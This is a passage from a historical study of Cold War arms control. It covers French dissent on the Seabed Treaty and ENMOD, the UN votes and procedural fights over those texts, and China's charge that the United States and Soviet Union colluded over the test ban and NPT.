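Klein reports that most small and medium-sized states made criticisms like France's in 1969, and that the superpowers then accepted amendments only on minor points. The Ethiopian delegate called the new draft a synthesis of all the suggestions. Both descriptions seem exaggerated, because Article V and the new Article III mattered to the states that had asked for them but did not change which weapons the treaty banned.

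Italy supported the treaty even though its criticisms were very close to France's. Speaking on the same day as Ethiopia, the Italian delegate told the First Committee that the piecemeal method had produced only measures of "non-armament" and warned that negotiators might end up making the arms race tolerable instead of ending it. Italy had already agreed to co-sponsor the resolution commending the treaty.

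Other states with doubts about the treaty explained in the Assembly on 7 December why they had decided to support it (UN General Assembly 1970). Indonesia, like France, would have preferred complete demilitarisation. It also disliked the reference to the 1958 convention, which it had not joined and which did not suit a country of some 13,000 islands. After the committee stage, it consulted other governments and concluded that a total ban was impossible for the time being. It voted for the treaty because Article V made it a starting point. Denmark had taken much the same view a year earlier, when it told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the draft was a first step towards demilitarising the seabed.

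Kuwait objected mainly to the procedure. It abstained in committee because it thought all states should take part in drafting a treaty, and it complained that the great powers were treating some treaties as their private hunting ground. It then voted in favour, with a formal reservation about the method. Indonesia had a similar grievance, because the Geneva committee admitted no observers and Indonesia saw the text only when the Assembly's session began.

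France had less reason to complain about this than most countries. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970), the United States sent the revised draft of April 1970 to all NATO capitals and instructed its embassies to give it to their host governments. France had left NATO's integrated military command but remained in the alliance, so its officials should have had the text months before Indonesia's did.

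A vote in favour also carried little obligation. Indonesia and Kuwait said their votes did not commit them to signing. The treaty received 104 votes in December, but only 65 governments signed it on the first day, 11 February 1971. The list of signatories that the British government gave Parliament a few days later doesn't include Indonesia or Kuwait. It also doesn't include Chile, which had voted yes "with the same reservations" it had made in committee.

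Steady lobbying also helped. The US State Department's *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970) reports that by late October twenty members of the Geneva committee, including the United States and the Soviet Union, were ready to sponsor the resolution. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, worried at the last minute that the new consultation rules might entitle Israel to take part in a dispute. It wanted the superpowers to repeat that any UN member could still go directly to the Security Council, and the American negotiator saw no difficulty with this. An Indian expert wanted the resolution to mention further seabed negotiations, and a Swedish delegate agreed to try to talk him out of it.

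Only Peru and El Salvador voted against the treaty. Peru's argument was almost the same as France's. It said the treaty was not disarmament and was meagre even as arms control, because it allowed nuclear weapons in coastal zones that had none. El Salvador wanted to ban nuclear weapons from coast to coast because of the danger of contamination. It also thought the text was badly drafted. Its delegate pointed out that twelve miles measured down a sloping seabed end closer to the shore than twelve miles measured on the surface.

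He suspected that the treaty was also meant to strengthen some powers' views on the law of the sea. That issue probably mattered a good deal to El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador, which all claimed 200 miles of sea. France had no such claim. It was the only one of the four governments withholding their votes whose dissent cannot be explained largely by that dispute, and the only one with nuclear weapons.

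### Why France has stayed out

In February 1971 the British government still hoped that France and China would sign. China acceded twenty years later, which left France as the only NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon state that had not joined the treaty. Klein did not blame France for staying out, because he thought the treaty had too little substance for anyone to present it as a model of even partial disarmament. But such a treaty would also have demanded little of France, so his argument better explains why France's absence did little harm than why France stayed out.

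France's original decision was partly a matter of principle. It had said since 1968 that it doubted the value of a separate seabed measure, and Mattéi's first and third objections accurately described the treaty's limits. But principle doesn't explain why France accepted a similar ban in orbit. On the seabed, France had shallows to defend and claims to protect, and it had no such coastal interests in orbit. This is the most likely reason it treated the two treaties differently.

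France offered to give up all weapons on the deep seabed, including nuclear weapons, so a general wish to keep its nuclear options open is a weaker explanation for its objections than it might seem. France may have made the offer knowing that the Americans would refuse, but nothing in the record shows this. If the offer was sincere, France wanted to keep the freedom to place nuclear weapons on the seabed only near its coasts, if at all.

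The reasons for staying out seem to have changed since then. Some fifty years later, the Académie repeats the old French criticisms of the treaty's weak control and small effect on the arms race, but quotes no later government statement explaining France's absence. It advises France not to join and gives its own reasons.

The first objection is that the treaty is obsolete. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea opens the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and the Académie concludes that nuclear weapons are already unlawful there. This inference is doubtful, because the convention's detailed rules for that area concern the exploration and mining of resources and don't obviously forbid nuclear weapons, whereas the Seabed Treaty does so expressly. Moreover, the United States had ratified the Seabed Treaty but had not joined the 1982 convention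 when the Académie wrote.

The Académie concedes that the treaty still has marginal value on national continental shelves, between 12 miles and 200 or sometimes 350 miles from shore. This zone overlaps the area where Mattéi had wanted coastal states to be free to act as they chose.

The treaty also presents technical difficulties because it defines its coastal zone through the 1958 convention, while France has used the 1982 convention since ratifying it in 1996. France would probably need to attach an interpretative declaration if it joined. The 1982 convention also moved the territorial waters of archipelagic states further out, which leaves it unclear where the treaty's exemption ends for them and bears out Indonesia's worry in 1970. The parties could replace the reference to the 1958 convention only at a review conference, and in the Académie's view those conferences have never agreed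 on common definitions. FAS, however, reports that the conferences of 1977, 1983 and 1989 all found the treaty effective. Both accounts can be true, since parties can be content with a ban that nobody is challenging and still fail to improve it.

The Académie puts most weight on political objections. If France joined this treaty, governments hostile to nuclear weapons would ask why it did not join others. "Above all", other states might think France was changing its doctrine of deterrence. This concern about nuclear policy would apply even if France had no intention of ever putting a nuclear weapon under water.

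The Académie only advises the French government, which may have other reasons. But its argument is consistent with the armed forces ministry's published strategy for the deep seabed. As the Académie describes it, the strategy is mainly about surveying the ocean floor, watching over French interests there and protecting submarine cables. It doesn't explicitly mention deploying weapons. The Académie would rather France sought a new agreement on the security of cables and pipelines, attached to the 1982 convention, though it expects long and uncertain negotiations.

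## France, China and the Environmental Modification Convention

France abstained on the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), as it had on the Seabed Treaty, but far more governments disliked the ENMOD text. When the UN General Assembly adopted the ENMOD resolution on 10 December 1976, 38 of the 134 governments that voted did not vote in favour, compared with four of 108 on the Seabed Treaty.

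Some of these critics had accepted the Seabed Treaty despite their doubts. Kuwait, which had voted yes in 1970 while objecting to the procedure, now voted no. Chile moved from a yes with reservations to an abstention. France was still isolated among its allies, since every other NATO member voted for ENMOD. The only other European state to withhold its support was Albania, which voted no. France doesn't seem to have led the dissenters, since eight of its former territories in sub-Saharan Africa voted for the convention and six abstained.

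China's failure to vote on ENMOD was almost certainly deliberate. According to the UN General Assembly's *96th Plenary Meeting* (1976), China voted for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East immediately before the ENMOD vote and for one in South Asia immediately after. It also voted against resolutions on a nuclear test ban and the NPT that afternoon, so its delegates were present and willing to vote no.

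### The threshold

The main dispute was over the clause that limits ENMOD's ban to techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". Such techniques might include setting off an earthquake or tidal wave, or changing an ocean current.

The Geneva committee, whose full name was by then the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), attached a working group's report on the convention to its own report for the year. The agreed understandings define the three adjectives as follows:

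- *Widespread* means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- *Long-lasting* means going on for months, or for about a season.
- *Severe* means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

An effect that meets any one of these definitions is enough to break the treaty. ENMOD does not forbid an army to thicken the fog over an enemy airfield for a morning, even if two aircraft scrape wings on the runway as a result. The army has used the technique as a weapon and caused damage, but the effect covers only a few square kilometres, lasts a few hours and does no serious harm.

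Mexico attacked the clause in the Assembly just before the vote. Its delegate, Marín Bosch, restated Article I as giving each party the right to damage another with these techniques, as long as the effects were not widespread, long-lasting or severe. He found it alarming that a convention could legitimise such acts. Governments would also have to judge the effects, and he thought their judgements would inevitably be partly subjective.

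Marín Bosch exaggerated the gap in the ban. He said that the clause would tolerate effects that covered less than several hundred square kilometres or lasted less than a season, as if falling below either limit were enough to make them legal. A man-made flood that drowned one valley in a day would be neither widespread nor long-lasting, but it would be illegal because it was severe.

The understandings narrow the gap further. Gutiérrez, the delegate of Bolivia, a co-sponsor of the resolution, pointed out that they list earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in weather patterns and several other phenomena. If a state causes one of these by hostile use of the techniques, the damage is presumed to be widespread, long-lasting or severe, or reasonably expected to be, so nobody would need to measure the effects of a man-made earthquake before calling it a violation.

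The presumption works less well for small changes in the weather. An army might seed clouds over a single mountain pass and delay a convoy for three days. The effect seems too small to fall under Article I, but the list of weather changes includes clouds and precipitation, so the presumption might cover it. The treaty itself doesn't settle the question.

Mexico had a better argument about precedent. Marín Bosch said that no law yet existed on environmental warfare, so the first treaty would influence whatever followed. He also asked why the sponsors kept the limiting words if they wanted a complete ban. In their resolution, the sponsors described the convention as intended to prohibit such warfare "effectively" and eliminate its dangers, yet they also asked the Geneva committee to keep the problem of averting those dangers under review. Gutiérrez replied in effect that an imperfect treaty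 could improve, since ENMOD allowed for amendments and review conferences.

In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a complete ban, under which states would neither develop these techniques for military purposes nor use them under any circumstances. Marín Bosch said that one superpower had declared the narrower Article I non-negotiable from the outset, and that the other had supported it despite having first proposed a total ban. He named neither government, but he evidently meant that the Soviet Union had given way to the United States, as it had over the seabed.

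### Verification

These arguments were less about verification than about the threshold. Under ENMOD, a party that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, and can then complain to the UN Security Council. The superpowers could veto action there, which was also a problem under the Seabed Treaty.

The clearest worry about compliance was over peaceful uses. Gutiérrez observed that a civilian project could harm a neighbouring country badly enough to lead to war, and he doubted that anyone could always tell a hostile technique from a peaceful one. Italy had suggested in Geneva that states should be liable for damage from peaceful projects, partly to discourage them from disguising prohibited activities as peaceful ones. Egypt regretted that the convention did not mention liability, and Pakistan wanted states to have a duty to prevent such damage.

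The threshold probably made verification harder because an investigator would have to establish both that a state had manipulated the weather and that the results were serious enough to violate the treaty. But it probably also helped by excluding very small effects, which a total ban would have covered and which are the hardest to distinguish from ordinary weather.

### Whether the Geneva committee had agreed

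Romania and Mexico, both members of the Geneva committee, denied that it had agreed on the text. On 22 November the Romanian delegate, Neagu, quoted Mexico's foreign secretary, Alfonso García Robles, who had said that the delegations in Geneva "failed this year to agree on the text of the convention". According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 39th Meeting* (1976), Neagu added that the committee made decisions by consensus, and that treating a draft as agreed despite strong objections would set a dangerous precedent. He also complained that the committee had spent too little time on the text and that the ban was not comprehensive.

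Mexico had contested the scope of the ban in Geneva, where it filed a working paper on the subject shortly before 3 September 1976 (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament meeting record, 1976). Marín Bosch told the Assembly that the committee had never recommended the draft, and that the resolution wrongly said the committee had "completed and transmitted" it. In his view, the superpowers wanted results to show after five unproductive years and were using the Assembly to serve their own détente.

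He also called almost all the changes made in Geneva "purely cosmetic". That description did not fit the understandings, which gave the three adjectives an agreed meaning. But Article I still matched the superpowers' text of August 1975 word for word, much as the Seabed Treaty had kept their choice of weapons to ban.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the greater discontent over ENMOD. The Assembly voted on it nearly sixteen months after the United States and the Soviet Union presented their identical drafts, compared with fourteen months after their joint draft for the seabed treaty. But countries outside the Geneva committee had only the autumn of 1976 to study the finished ENMOD text.

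### The attempt to delay the convention

Mexico, Argentina, Panama and Peru first asked the Assembly to send the draft back to the Geneva committee. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1976), their resolution would have told the committee to keep negotiating until it had a widely acceptable text, and to report in a year. Finland introduced a rival resolution that would have opened the convention for signature as soon as possible. Romania could not support the Finnish version as it stood in November. It called the request to send the text back understandable but did not join it, and asked both sides not to press for a vote while talks continued.

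Both sides changed their drafts before the vote. On 2 December Mexico dropped its call for a return to Geneva and proposed that the Secretary-General send the text to all governments, collect their comments by 30 June 1977 and put the matter before the next session. Finland's group, which now included both superpowers, accepted a Nigerian amendment under which the Assembly would only "refer" the convention to governments for consideration, signature and ratification, rather than "commend" it as it had the Seabed Treaty.

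The First Committee voted on 3 December. On India's motion, it took Finland's draft first and adopted it. Finland and India then moved to take no further action on Mexico's draft, and the motion passed narrowly.

| Vote | For–against–abstaining | France | China | Romania | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take Finland's draft first, 3 Dec | 59–31–30 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Adopt Finland's draft, 3 Dec | 89–11–25 | Abstained | Did not vote | For | Against |
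| Drop Mexico's draft, 3 Dec | 49–42–35 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Adopt the resolution in the full Assembly, 10 Dec | 96–8–30 | Abstained | Did not vote | For | Against |

Marín Bosch later added the 42 votes against dropping Mexico's draft to the 35 abstentions and concluded that 77 delegations had been ready to support it in one way or another. An abstention is poor evidence of support, so his count is too high. But 16 governments, including Luxembourg, Spain and Israel as well as Romania, voted for the convention and also voted against dropping Mexico's draft, so dissatisfaction with the procedure went beyond the governments that withheld their votes on the convention.

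Romania's final yes vote was less of a reversal than it looks. Neagu had welcomed the idea of a ban, praised the progress in Geneva and thanked the two superpowers for their drafts, but he had wanted the parties to commit to negotiating a comprehensive ban. The final resolution lacked that commitment, but it asked the committee to keep the dangers of environmental warfare under review. This may have been enough for Romania, though that is an inference. Mexico thought that many delegations had voted yes because of an intense campaign by the superpowers.

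### What France and China objected to

Neither France nor China explained its position on ENMOD when the full Assembly voted. The reasons suggested here are inferred from their votes and their policies on other treaties.

The evidence is strongest that France and China objected to the procedure. Both voted with Mexico against the two procedural motions, and France was the only NATO member to oppose both. Mexico's revised draft would have given every government several months to comment on the text. This mattered especially to France and China, the two nuclear powers that took no part in the Geneva committee. A government could oppose a motion to drop a draft without supporting the draft, but one that opposed both motions was unlikely to be indifferent to the procedure.

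France may also have disliked the threshold. It had wanted a wider ban on the deep seabed than the superpowers would accept, so a complete ban on environmental warfare would have been consistent with its policy. But its votes on ENMOD do not show that it wanted Article I to go further. Mexico clearly did want this, and it voted against the convention.

An objection to verification would also fit French policy. France had criticised weak control in both the Seabed Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and ENMOD had no permanent inspectorate. However, no vote in December 1976 depended on verification, so the only support for this explanation is the analogy with the earlier treaties.

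Later on 3 December, France explained another abstention, on a resolution about carrying out the conclusions of an NPT review conference. The French delegate, Mistral, agreed with several of the resolution's provisions but said that France had not signed the treaty and was not qualified to judge how its parties should apply it. According to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 52nd Meeting* (1976), he called the NPT "res inter alios acta", a legal phrase for a matter settled between others.

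This reason does not fit ENMOD well. The convention had no parties in December 1976, and the Assembly was inviting France to become one. France had also taken sides in the procedural votes, and a government determined to leave the matter to others would probably not have done so. France's abstention therefore looks more like mild disapproval than the deliberate detachment it claimed towards the NPT.

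China voted on how the First Committee should handle ENMOD but would not vote on the convention itself, either there or in the full Assembly. This refusal fits its general view that such treaties were superpower collusion. But China cast the only vote against the NPT resolution in the First Committee. Its no votes on the NPT and the test ban suggest that it treated ENMOD less severely, perhaps because it objected more to who wrote the convention than to its aim.

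### France's position since 1976

France is still outside ENMOD, whereas China acceded in 2005. The reasons for France's continued absence are also a matter of inference.

Little in the convention suggests that nuclear weapons were the reason for abstention, though they are an obvious possibility. ENMOD covers the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, which does not include the ordinary destruction from a nuclear explosion. The ban would apply to a state that exploded a bomb to cause an earthquake or a tidal wave, but France could accept this limit and keep its nuclear force. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all voted for the convention, as did India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

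France could still have a political reason to stay out if its officials fear that joining would look like a change in its doctrine of nuclear deterrence, as the Académie de marine feared about the Seabed Treaty. That fear would be harder to justify here, because ENMOD does not restrict where states may put nuclear weapons. France may also have had little reason to reconsider, since joining would bring it few obvious benefits and staying out has not required it to defend any programme of environmental warfare.

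## China's charge of superpower collusion

China chose not to vote on ENMOD in 1976, but some of its earlier absences were involuntary. Beijing had no delegates at the United Nations until the General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic on 25 October 1971. The Geneva committee kept a seat for France but had none for China. The Chinese government therefore had a grievance about its exclusion as well as an argument against the treaties.

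### Exclusion and refusal

Hall's 1979 thesis, *Analysis of The People's Republic of China's Behavior in the United Nations*, puts Beijing's exclusion from the UN at twenty-two years. Taipei cast the Chinese vote for the Seabed Treaty. The General Assembly's roll call has a blank beside Albania, then Beijing's closest ally, and that blank is probably a better guide to how the People's Republic would have behaved.

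Holding China's UN seat did not determine which government could join a treaty, because the three depositaries of the first five treaties did not all recognise the same governments. Washington recognised Taipei as the government of China until 1979, while Moscow had recognised Beijing since 1949 and London since 1950. A government could sign in any capital that would receive it, and its signature did not imply recognition by the other two depositaries. The test ban's negotiators needed this arrangement mainly for East Germany, which signed in Moscow in August 1963 although Washington denied that it was a state. Taipei signed in Washington later that month.

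The same arrangement let Taipei join the biological convention as China after losing the UN seat. Beijing could not stop Washington from accepting Taipei's signatures, though it later declared them void.

The People's Republic could also have used the rule, by signing in Moscow or London, so its exclusion explains the missing signatures at most in part. If Beijing had signed in Moscow while Taipei signed in Washington, two governments would have been listed as China for the same treaty, and Beijing insisted that there was only one China. That may have made signing less attractive, but the Chinese government gave much more important reasons for refusing.

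### The charge from 1963 to 1974

The charge began with the test ban treaty, which the Chinese government called "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators in Moscow finished their work. Taiwan Today, a Taipei magazine unsympathetic to Beijing, quotes the phrase and adds that China accused the Soviet government of reversing its policy and selling out both peoples. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' much later summary, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, presents the statement as a plan for nuclear disarmament, which it also was.

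A week later Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, made China's case to his American counterpart, John Moors Cabot. The two governments had no diplomatic relations and talked through these ambassadors. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Wang said the treaty made it legal for the United States to go on manufacturing nuclear weapons, testing them underground and using them, while it restricted countries that needed protection from those weapons. He asked how a few nuclear powers could decide such a question on their own, and said that nobody could settle a major international question without China. He also resented a recent speech in which Kennedy had spoken of responsible and irresponsible countries. Cabot thought Wang was more emotional than he had been for some time.

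Much of China's criticism resembled France's, but China also claimed that the treaty was aimed at China and that Moscow was a knowing partner. In a statement of 15 August, it disclosed that the Soviet government had agreed in 1957 to help it with nuclear technology and had cancelled the agreement in June 1959. China described the cancellation as a gift to the Americans before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, visited the United States that September.

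*Between Aid and Restriction*, a study by Shen and Xia based on Chinese archives, finds that Soviet help gave China a comprehensive nuclear industry, and that the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. It calls their withdrawal a significant setback that came far too late to stop the programme.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The Chinese government's statement that day, *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), again called the test ban a fraud and an attempt to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of three powers. It argued that China would not have needed the bomb if the others had agreed to ban all nuclear weapons. In another translation, the government says it "is forced to conduct nuclear tests" by the growing American threat. The statement also promised that China would never use nuclear weapons first. China still counted Britain among the monopolists and named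 only the United States as a threat.

By 1968 China blamed both superpowers. In June the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT a nuclear fraud that Washington and Moscow had hatched together. China soon extended its criticism to the seabed. When a Chinese delegate first addressed the UN seabed committee in March 1972, he supported the Latin American states that claimed 200 miles of sea and accused both superpowers of trying to dominate the oceans.

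Qiao Guanhua, who led China's first delegation to the United Nations General Assembly, made the argument there on 15 November 1971. He said that China would never become a superpower and repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. He added that the United States and the Soviet Union could easily make the same pledge if they truly wanted disarmament.

Deng Xiaoping made the charge most fully in a speech to the UN General Assembly in April 1974. He said the superpowers' collusion was partial and temporary, while their contention was permanent. He dismissed their talks on limiting strategic arms as empty and their agreements as a façade.

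The weakness of this formula is that it fits almost any evidence, since it counts agreement on a treaty as collusion and a quarrel as contention. A more sensible reading is that the superpowers are rivals who cooperate against outsiders, as two competing firms might lobby together for a licensing rule that keeps out a third. They should then agree easily on treaties that restrain outsiders and have trouble with treaties that restrain each other. Their record up to 1971 fits this reading reasonably well, but the 1972 treaty on missile defences does not, because it restrained only the two of them.

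Without the invective, the charge makes four claims:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union settle the text in private before other countries see it.
2. The treaties leave the superpowers' own nuclear arsenals intact.
3. The cost falls on countries with few nuclear weapons or none.
4. The treaties exist in order to preserve the superpowers' lead.

A government could decline to sign because of the first three alone, since a treaty can have bad effects that nobody intended. But only the fourth makes the charge one of collusion, and it is the hardest to prove.

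### Who drafted, and who could change the draft

China's claim that two powers drafted the treaties in private is mostly accurate, but Britain also took part in the Moscow talks of July 1963. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's chief negotiator, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that the British delegation sat beside the American one during the opening meeting with Khrushchev, which lasted more than three hours.

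The negotiators also wanted some outsiders to join. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks shows that the Soviet draft listed France among the original signatories. Khrushchev agreed to drop France only after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later. Harriman believed that Khrushchev could not get China to agree. The superpowers thus left China out of the drafting in 1963 but would have welcomed its signature.

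Countries without nuclear weapons won changes to the later treaties, such as the NPT's review conference and fairer wording on verification in the Seabed Treaty. Beijing was right that other governments had little say over each treaty's central prohibition, but it overstated its case if it meant that they had no influence at all.

Other countries first raised most of the subjects of these treaties. The seabed treaty grew out of a Maltese proposal, and India had called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. The dissertation *Into the bargain* begins the history of the NPT with a resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons that Ireland, a small neutral country, proposed at the United Nations in 1958, ten years before the superpowers finished their text. It rejects American and Soviet hegemony as an explanation for the treaty. The superpowers may still have used the idea for their own ends,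 but it also had supporters with nothing to gain from a superpower monopoly.

### Whose arsenals and whose burden

Washington hardly disagreed with the second claim. Wang told Cabot that even Kennedy could not deny that the test ban left American nuclear strength unharmed. Cabot answered that the United States wanted general and complete disarmament, that this was impossible without verification, and that the treaty was a first step. He thus defended the treaty but conceded Wang's point. Even the biological convention, the only one of the six treaties that required states to destroy weapons, did not affect nuclear arsenals.

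Cabot had a fair point about verification. China's 1963 plan asked all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons and close their weapons laboratories, but the text that Zhou Enlai, the premier, sent to other governments doesn't mention inspection.

The third claim is true of some treaties but not others. The test ban would have hurt China more than any other country. China had not yet tested a nuclear device in August 1963, and it did not test underground until 1969. If it had signed and complied, it would have had to give up its October 1964 test, which would probably have delayed its bomb by years.

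*The Nuclear Club*, a history of the NPT, points out that the treaty counted the People's Republic among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1968 China could have signed in Moscow or London, kept its bomb and gained legal recognition for it. The burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan and India. China was denouncing a privilege it would have shared, which suggests that its objection was sincere, though Beijing may have disliked being grouped with the other nuclear powers more than it disliked the privilege.

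The other four treaties put the same prohibitions on every party. China could not yet have placed nuclear weapons in orbit or on the ocean floor, so banning them there took away no option it had at the time. It is hard to see the Seabed Treaty as a way to constrain China, and China's complaint about unequal burdens rests on the test ban and the NPT.

### What Washington wanted in 1963

American records largely confirm China's suspicions about American motives. On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He thought a treaty without China would mean little, and he believed the Soviet leaders were as interested as he was in using one to put pressure on Beijing.

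Officials worked on the idea for the next six months. Burr and Richelson (2001) published many of the documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The day after the council meeting, Harriman wrote to Kennedy that co-operation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". He had in mind a bargain based on two shared fears, of a Chinese bomb and a German one.

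The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to persuade or compel China to accept a test ban. Their study of 29 April covered options from diplomatic pressure to a nuclear attack on a Chinese target. They advised that joint measures with the Soviet Union offered the best chance, that acting alone would invite retaliation, and that nothing could guarantee China's compliance even if it signed.

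On 17 May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the matter over lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Bundy wanted a "private and serious exchange of views" on China. Dobrynin did not want one and complained instead about American plans to share nuclear weapons within NATO.

Thinking in Washington was sometimes extreme. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) draws attention to a journal entry of 21 June 1963 by Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The entry describes a White House meeting about the test ban talks and includes a passage on an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. The State Department left that passage out of its published record.

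Harriman then went to Moscow, instructed to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about how far Kennedy had thought this through, and some doubt that he was pressing for a military strike. Harriman reported on 18 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*, that he had used the subject of non-proliferation to "hammer away at China". He had raised China whenever he could with both Khrushchev and his foreign minister, without result.

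The US government publicly denied the charge. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, Peking Radio said in mid-August that the treaty was an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". A State Department spokesman replied that the treaty was "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone". He also said, apparently correctly, that there was no specific agreement with Moscow on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But his description of the treaty was misleading, given what Kennedy had told his advisers about the purpose of the talks.

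After Kennedy's death, American officials continued to consider action against China's nuclear program. Burr and Richelson include Bundy's note of a meeting on 15 September 1964, when President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but saw several possibilities for joint action with Moscow. Bundy met Dobrynin again at the end of the month, but no joint action followed, and China tested its bomb in October. By then Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had spent a year arguing that a nuclear China would probably be less reckless than his superiors feared, and that an attack would do serious political damage.

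If Kennedy meant the test ban to stop China from building a bomb, a treaty was a poor way to do it. It bound only its parties, and China was never likely to become one. China tested a bomb in the atmosphere fourteen months after the treaty was signed in Moscow, and broke no promise by doing so. The treaty could have stopped China only by shaming it or by giving someone else an excuse to act.

### What Moscow wanted

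The charge is less well supported on the Soviet side. Soviet officials rejected every American approach on China described in the records. According to a US intelligence memorandum of September 1963, published by the National Security Archive, Khrushchev played down the importance of a Chinese bomb when asked about it that July.

In the July telegram, Harriman theorized that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty, leaving China alone in refusing. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties were competing for influence over communist movements and over the newly independent states, where feeling against nuclear tests was strong. Harriman found support for the theory in a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, an editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Zhukov wanted all 130 countries to join and said that pressure from the underdeveloped ones, particularly in Africa,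 would then be extremely great. Harriman still called the theory too nebulous to guide his tactics.

China competed for the support of the same governments. Its officials asked Pakistan not to sign, or at least to attach conditions if not signing was too difficult. The Pakistani ambassador answered that attaching conditions would be easier than staying out.

Moscow replied publicly to China in long statements that August. In one, quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, Moscow said that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy. It also accused the Chinese leaders of not caring how nuclear weapons spread among capitalist states. It said that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons served all socialist countries, including China, and that Soviet leaders had tried more than once to convince Beijing of this. *Pravda* suggested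 that China's leaders wanted to set the United States and the Soviet Union on a collision course.

The point about capitalist states is the strongest part of the Soviet reply. China said it needed the bomb because a nuclear power threatened it and because every sovereign state has the right to defend itself. West Germany, whose armament the Soviet Union feared most, could have made the same argument, and China would have had no principled way to reject it. China answered that no country should have the bomb. This was consistent, but it gave the Soviet government no reason to feel safer in the meantime.

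The Soviet reply does not fully refute the charge, however. The statements confirm that Moscow opposed a Chinese bomb and had tried to talk China out of building one. In 1963 both superpowers wanted China to remain without nuclear weapons, and both hoped that the treaty would put pressure on Beijing. The records show no agreement between them to bring this about. Washington proposed one, but Moscow refused to discuss it. China was right about American intentions and at least partly right about Soviet ones, but the two governments seem to have been pursuing overlapping aims more than conspiring.

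### Coe and Vaynman's model

More than fifty years later, the American political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) took up the word "collusion", which the State Department had rejected. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* argues that the superpowers did collude over the NPT and that the treaty could not have worked otherwise. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) presents the article with reviews by several historians and political scientists.

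Coe and Vaynman use game theory to show that two familiar accounts of the treaty depend on each other. In the first, the superpowers form a cartel and impose an unequal rule on everyone else. In the second, states without the bomb strike a grand bargain, forgoing it in return for help with civil nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament.

Suppose, for example, that ten states could build a bomb. Eight would rather do without it as long as their neighbours do too, and two want it regardless. If nobody stops those two, their neighbours no longer have a reason to hold back, and the superpowers may soon face ten weapons programmes, too many to suppress. If the superpowers do stop the two, the other eight willingly go without the bomb, and enforcement remains easy.

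Neither superpower will do this alone, though, because while one spends money and loses goodwill coercing a state, the other can protect that state or help its own clients to arm. They have to act together, partly to share the burden and partly to make sure neither takes advantage of the other.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers did not agree in the 1950s because, until well into the 1960s, each expected to gain by letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Once France and China had the bomb, or were close to it, they became much harder for their patrons to manage, so both superpowers concluded that even proliferation to friendly states was dangerous. Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT and on a data set of how the superpowers treated states that failed to join or comply. They find support for their predictions and conclude that the treaty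 has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Beijing could have welcomed much of Coe and Vaynman's argument. They call the superpowers' dealings "collusion" rather than "cooperation" because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of certain states. Both superpowers also bribed and threatened some of their own clients into signing.

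Other parts of the theory count against the Chinese version. Most states in the model prefer a world with few nuclear powers and need the superpowers to police it, so they are not victims. The collusion also starts late. If each superpower was still willing to arm some clients until well into the 1960s, the settled partnership that China denounced in 1963 did not yet exist. Elisabeth Roehrlich, one of the reviewers, asks how the test ban fits in. By the time of the NPT, China already had the bomb, and the treaty recognized it as a nuclear power.

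Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of the Cold War, raises a different objection in the same forum. He accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the NPT's first article, but he doubts that trouble with France or China was the reason. In his view, the Soviet Union's main concern was always Germany, and both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974.

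Nuti's evidence seems stronger on the Soviet side than on the American one, where Kennedy's fear of China is well documented. It also counts against China's charge, because a superpower bent on preserving its lead over everyone else would have objected to the Indian test. The Soviet government treated non-proliferation as important for Germany but optional elsewhere.

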